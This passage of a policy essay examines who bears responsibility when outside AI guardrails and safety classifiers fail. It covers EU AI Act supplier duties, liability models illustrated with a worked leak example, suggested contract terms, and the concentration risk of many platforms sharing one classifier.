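Responsibility for guard models that anyone can download is less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that the company fine-tuned from its general-purpose gpt-oss models and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The exemption doesn't apply if the guard still counts as a general-purpose model, which a lawyer could argue either way. A company that hosts an open guard and sells access to it also seems to fall outside the exemption, because it supplies a service rather than the open files.

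Under the exemption, a developer that picks a free guardrail still has all its own obligations, but nobody has to help it meet them. It can, however, run whatever tests it likes on the downloaded files.

The omnibus also changes when the high-risk rules start. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would start them no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the adopted dates are similar, no developer can rely on Article 25(4) yet. Even when it applies, it covers only information and access. It doesn't determine who compensates an injured person or set a notice period for updates.

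### Where information gets lost between companies

A written agreement helps only if the two companies know about each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, examines how Article 25(4) could work when a product has several layers of suppliers. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. Microsoft supplies guardrails, so it has an interest in how far these duties reach.)

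Suppose the employer's hiring assistant runs through a gateway like Cloudflare's that uses another company's guard model. The employer has a contract with the gateway operator but not with the guard's maker, and may not know who that is. The maker may not know that its guard is checking job applications. Agents make this worse because they can connect to an outside service while running, before anyone has had a chance to sign a contract.

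Schnurr compares two ways for suppliers to pass information to the provider of a high-risk system. In a bilateral arrangement, every supplier deals directly with the provider. In a sequential one, each company informs its direct customer, which then informs its own. Article 25(4) mentions only bilateral agreements, but Schnurr recommends the sequential arrangement because it follows existing contracts.

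This is more practical, but any company in the chain can fail to pass a notice on. If each company passes on 90% of the notices that matter, a developer two steps from the maker receives 81% of them and one three steps away receives 73%. The developer also can't tell which ones are missing. Schnurr concedes that the Act largely doesn't specify what suppliers further up the chain owe each other and asks for official guidance.

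A guardrail contract needs to provide for both information the supplier sends unprompted, which Schnurr calls a push, and information the developer requests, a pull. A push suits updates, since a developer can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of, while a pull suits the investigation of a particular failure.

Logging is another gap, because the Act requires providers to retain the logs they control, but a hosted guardrail's logs usually stay with the vendor. Without those logs, the employer may be unable to tell whether the guardrail wrongly passed a text or never received it, and a different party is responsible for each failure.

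Schnurr lists information that suppliers may need to share, including how performance varies between settings, what can make it worse, vulnerabilities, and incidents found in other systems that use the same part. Suppliers often regard such data as secret, so Schnurr suggests publishing the harmless parts, sending sensitive parts only to customers, and letting a regulator or a trusted third party check the rest. An independent auditor could do this checking well.

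Schnurr proposes deciding how much a developer may ask for by looking at how strongly the part affects the system's risks. A guardrail exists to reduce risk, so by this test its vendor should have to share a lot.

Schnurr's proposals on scope are less convincing for guardrails. A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and it could rule out high-risk uses in its terms. That is reasonable for a search engine that an agent happens to call, but a guardrail vendor could easily use it to avoid duties while still advertising safety. Schnurr partly closes this loophole, because the exclusion would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and knowingly accepted the high-risk use.

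### Three positions on liability

Better information reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the online shop's assistant sometimes drafts an answer containing another customer's home address. The shop buys an output check to stop these answers, and a laboratory certifies that the check misses 10% of them with the shop's current model. The assistant drafts 100 such answers a month, so ten addresses leak each month.

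Then the model's provider releases an update. The new model writes addresses in a format that the guardrail handles badly, and the miss rate rises to 30%, although the guardrail hasn't changed. Thirty addresses now leak each month. The shop notices after two months, when 60 addresses have leaked, 40 more than it would have expected from the certificate. A stalker uses one of the leaked addresses to find and injure a customer, who sues.

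#### The developer answers for everything it ships

One view holds the developer responsible, so if a shop builds in an outside guardrail and a customer sues, the shop pays. The AI Act takes roughly this approach to high-risk systems, since suppliers must help the provider comply but the provider keeps the obligations. OpenAI takes a similar position as a supplier. Its *CSAM guidance* says developers are responsible for ensuring that their users use OpenAI's services lawfully, and its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the guard's verdicts.

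The best argument for this position is that only the developer controls the whole product. The shop chose the model and the guardrail, can read its own complaints, and could have switched the assistant off. The customer has never heard of the other companies and should not have to work out which one failed. People who sue over AI products tend to start with the company whose name is on the product. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, though that case isn't about an outside guardrail.

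The example also shows the weakness of this position. If the model's provider made the update silently, the shop bore the loss from a change it could not see. The vendor could have tested the new model once for all its customers, but it has little reason to if the customers bear the whole loss. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers and a test costs $5,000. If every customer ran the test, they would spend $5 million to learn what the vendor could have learned for $5,000. Many small customers would not test at all.

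#### The vendor shares liability for what it claimed

A vendor that advertises a 10% miss rate invites developers to rely on that figure, and usually only the vendor knows how it got the figure. Regulators already hold companies responsible for similar claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had put the detector's accuracy on ordinary text at 53%.

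The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, goes beyond advertised claims. It lets injured people seek compensation from the maker of a defective component, including software, as well as from the maker of the finished product. The injured customer could therefore also pursue the vendor if the guardrail counts as defective. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so the other 59 people would have no claim under it merely because their addresses leaked. It excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

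In the example, the vendor's liability for its claims depends on their exact wording. If it promised a 10% miss rate "with any model", the promise was false. If it promised 10% with the old model, the claim was true and the vendor owes nothing. Vendors would soon learn to limit their claims to a specific model. That would be an improvement, because developers would know that the figure doesn't apply to a new model, but the shop would still bear the consequences of all the extra leaks.

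Causation is also hard to prove. Ten of the 30 leaks a month would have happened even at the certified miss rate. The chance that any one leak is among the 20 extra ones is therefore about 67%, which is enough for a court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard. If the miss rate had risen only to 18%, the chance would be 8 in 18, or 44%, and each victim would fail to prove causation even though nearly half of the leaks were extra.

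A more serious objection is that this kind of liability can reward vendors for publishing nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues describe fear of criticism or liability as a major obstacle to publishing child-safety test results. OpenAI disclosed a detection rate of 61.3% for one group of children. Other vendors may do better or worse, but they have published nothing that a customer could hold them to. Liability for claims would work properly only if vendors also had to publish their error rates.

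#### Certification gives the developer some protection

Supporters of certification want to reward developers that use tested controls. SB 813, as introduced in the California Senate in 2025, would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if they held a certificate from an approved private body. The bill covered AI models and applications, not outside guardrails, but the idea extends easily to guardrails.

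The best argument for legally protecting developers who use certified guardrails is that small companies need a standard they can meet. A small company can't judge a classifier's training data, but it can buy a certified product, install it as the certificate requires and keep records. If doing this makes no difference in court, the company may choose the cheapest guardrail or none. Protection would also create steady demand for independent tests, which are scarce.

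Under a simple version of this rule, the certificate in the example would still protect the shop after the miss rate had tripled, and the shop would have less reason to look for the problem. Even without an update, the certificate doesn't cover how the shop uses the guardrail, such as whether it leaves the phone app unprotected.

A better version would end the protection after a short retesting period that starts when the underlying model changes. With a 30-day period, the shop would be protected for the 20 extra leaks in the first month but responsible for the 20 in the second. This would give it a good reason to subscribe to its provider's change notices and retest quickly. But the customers whose addresses leaked in the first month would need compensation from someone else, perhaps an insurance fund that certified vendors pay into.

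The three positions conflict less once the customer's claim is separated from the developer's. The injured customer should be able to claim from the developer, the only company the customer can easily identify. The developer should then be able to recover part of the money from a vendor that made false statements or a model provider that broke a promise to announce updates. A current certificate could count as evidence that the developer took care, but it shouldn't decide the case by itself. Under this arrangement the developer would pay for the leaks first, so a small developer would still need insurance, or contracts good enough to recover the money.

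### What the contract has to settle

Most developers that use an outside guardrail will not be able to rely on Article 25(4), so their contract with the supplier has to set out who is responsible for what. The terms below are suggestions based on the failures described so far.

| Matter | A term that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Audit rights | The developer or its auditor may test the exact version in use and receives scores as well as verdicts |
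| Notice of changes | The vendor announces new weights, categories and default thresholds 30 days ahead; the developer reports a new underlying model or a new use |
| Failure data | The vendor passes on confirmed misses and incidents from other customers, without identifying them |
| Customers' text | The contract states what the vendor may store, for how long, and whether it may train on it |
| Outages | The contract sets a time limit for verdicts, says whether requests then stop or pass, and names who receives the alert |
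| Withdrawal | The vendor keeps the old service running long enough for a comparison with its replacement |
| Publication | An auditor may publish error rates, after a fixed period for repairing security flaws |

The vendor and the developer have to notify each other of changes. The vendor knows when it retrains the guardrail, but only the developer knows when it has changed its underlying model or started using a chat filter on an agent's tool calls. If the developer reports such a change, the vendor can warn it that the guardrail has never been tested on that kind of text.

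Thirty days' notice is enough only if the developer can retest in that time. Waiting that long for an urgent repair would let attackers keep exploiting a known flaw. The vendor should be free to repair such a flaw at once if it tells customers the same day and keeps the old version available for comparison.

Rules on failure data can easily conflict with rules on customers' text. A vendor that immediately deletes every message protects privacy, but it can't investigate a miss that the shop reports three weeks later. The shop can solve this by keeping the messages itself and sending the vendor only confirmed misses, with names and addresses removed. That won't work for images of child abuse, which the app should send only through the legal reporting route.

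The terms on withdrawal become important when a vendor leaves the market, as users of the Perspective API are now finding. If the shop needed six weeks to compare the old guardrail with its replacement, three months' notice would be reasonable, but two weeks' notice would be far too short.

Publication of the results is the part of an audit that vendors are most likely to resist. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Under a similar clause in a guardrail contract, an auditor who found a 40% miss rate could tell only the customer who paid for the audit. Every other customer would have to pay for another audit to find out.

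Small developers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go elsewhere. Article 25(4) allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge. If vendors adopt these as their standard terms, they could help even companies outside the high-risk rules. A large platform that negotiates good terms could also help by asking the vendor to offer them to everyone.

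Documentation can also determine whether anyone uses a guardrail. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, report from their own experience that organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to install them. Coop shows a model card for each outside tool it connects to, even when every field is empty, to push vendors to disclose more.

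### Many products behind one guardrail

A contract divides responsibility between two companies, but a popular guardrail can fail for thousands at once. One version of Llama Guard has accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads on Hugging Face. There are even fewer choices in child safety. Rodriguez and colleagues say platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to detect new abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists two from other suppliers, Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API.

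OpenAI has also been a customer in this market. In September 2025, it was using Thorn's classifier on content people uploaded to its products, according to its *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. A flaw in that classifier could therefore have affected ChatGPT as well as many social networks.

When platforms share a classifier, the weakness that OpenAI reported is more likely to let an image past all of them. Suppose someone uploads one abusive image of a Black child to five platforms. If each platform uses a different classifier with a 38.7% miss rate, and the classifiers' errors are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the image is 0.387⁵, or about 0.9%. If all five use the same classifier with the same threshold, they get the same score for the image, so the chance that all five miss it is 38.7%, more than 40 times as high.

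This matters a great deal for abuse images because once one platform detects an image, a reviewer confirms it, and NCMEC adds its hash to the list, every other platform that uses the list can match it. Real classifiers probably miss some of the same content, so using different ones would help less than the calculation suggests. No one can measure the benefit until other vendors publish comparable results.

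Shared guardrails also benefit attackers. A trick that gets past one company's filter will often work on every company that uses the same filter, so attackers can justify spending much more time looking for one. If the guardrail is free to download, they can practise on their own computers without anyone noticing. OpenAI's vetting of customers makes this harder to do with its image classifier, but it also makes independent testing harder.

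Sharing a guardrail also has advantages, since one audit or repair benefits every customer. ROOST points out that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. For a platform with no detection, a classifier that catches 61% of images in the group where it performs worst is still a large improvement, so it would be bad advice to tell that platform to wait for a more diverse market.

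A vendor can reduce the danger by releasing updates gradually. If it has 10,000 customers and sends each update to 1% of them first, a bad update reaches 100 customers before someone can stop it. The vendor should tell those customers that they are in the first group, so they can watch their logs more closely.

Customers also need a way to learn about each other's incidents. Schnurr suggests that the industry set up a shared database of AI incidents, as aviation and cybersecurity have done, with protection for trade secrets. For guardrails, each entry should include the guardrail's version and the underlying model. If several customers report more misses after moving to the same model, others can test before they switch.

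A large platform can also run two classifiers from different vendors and send an image to reviewers if either flags it. Coop supports both OpenAI's classifier and Google's. If each missed 38.7% of the images in some group and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss about 15%. If they missed the same images, the second would only add false alarms for the reviewers. The platform can estimate how much their errors overlap by counting the confirmed images that only one classifier flagged.
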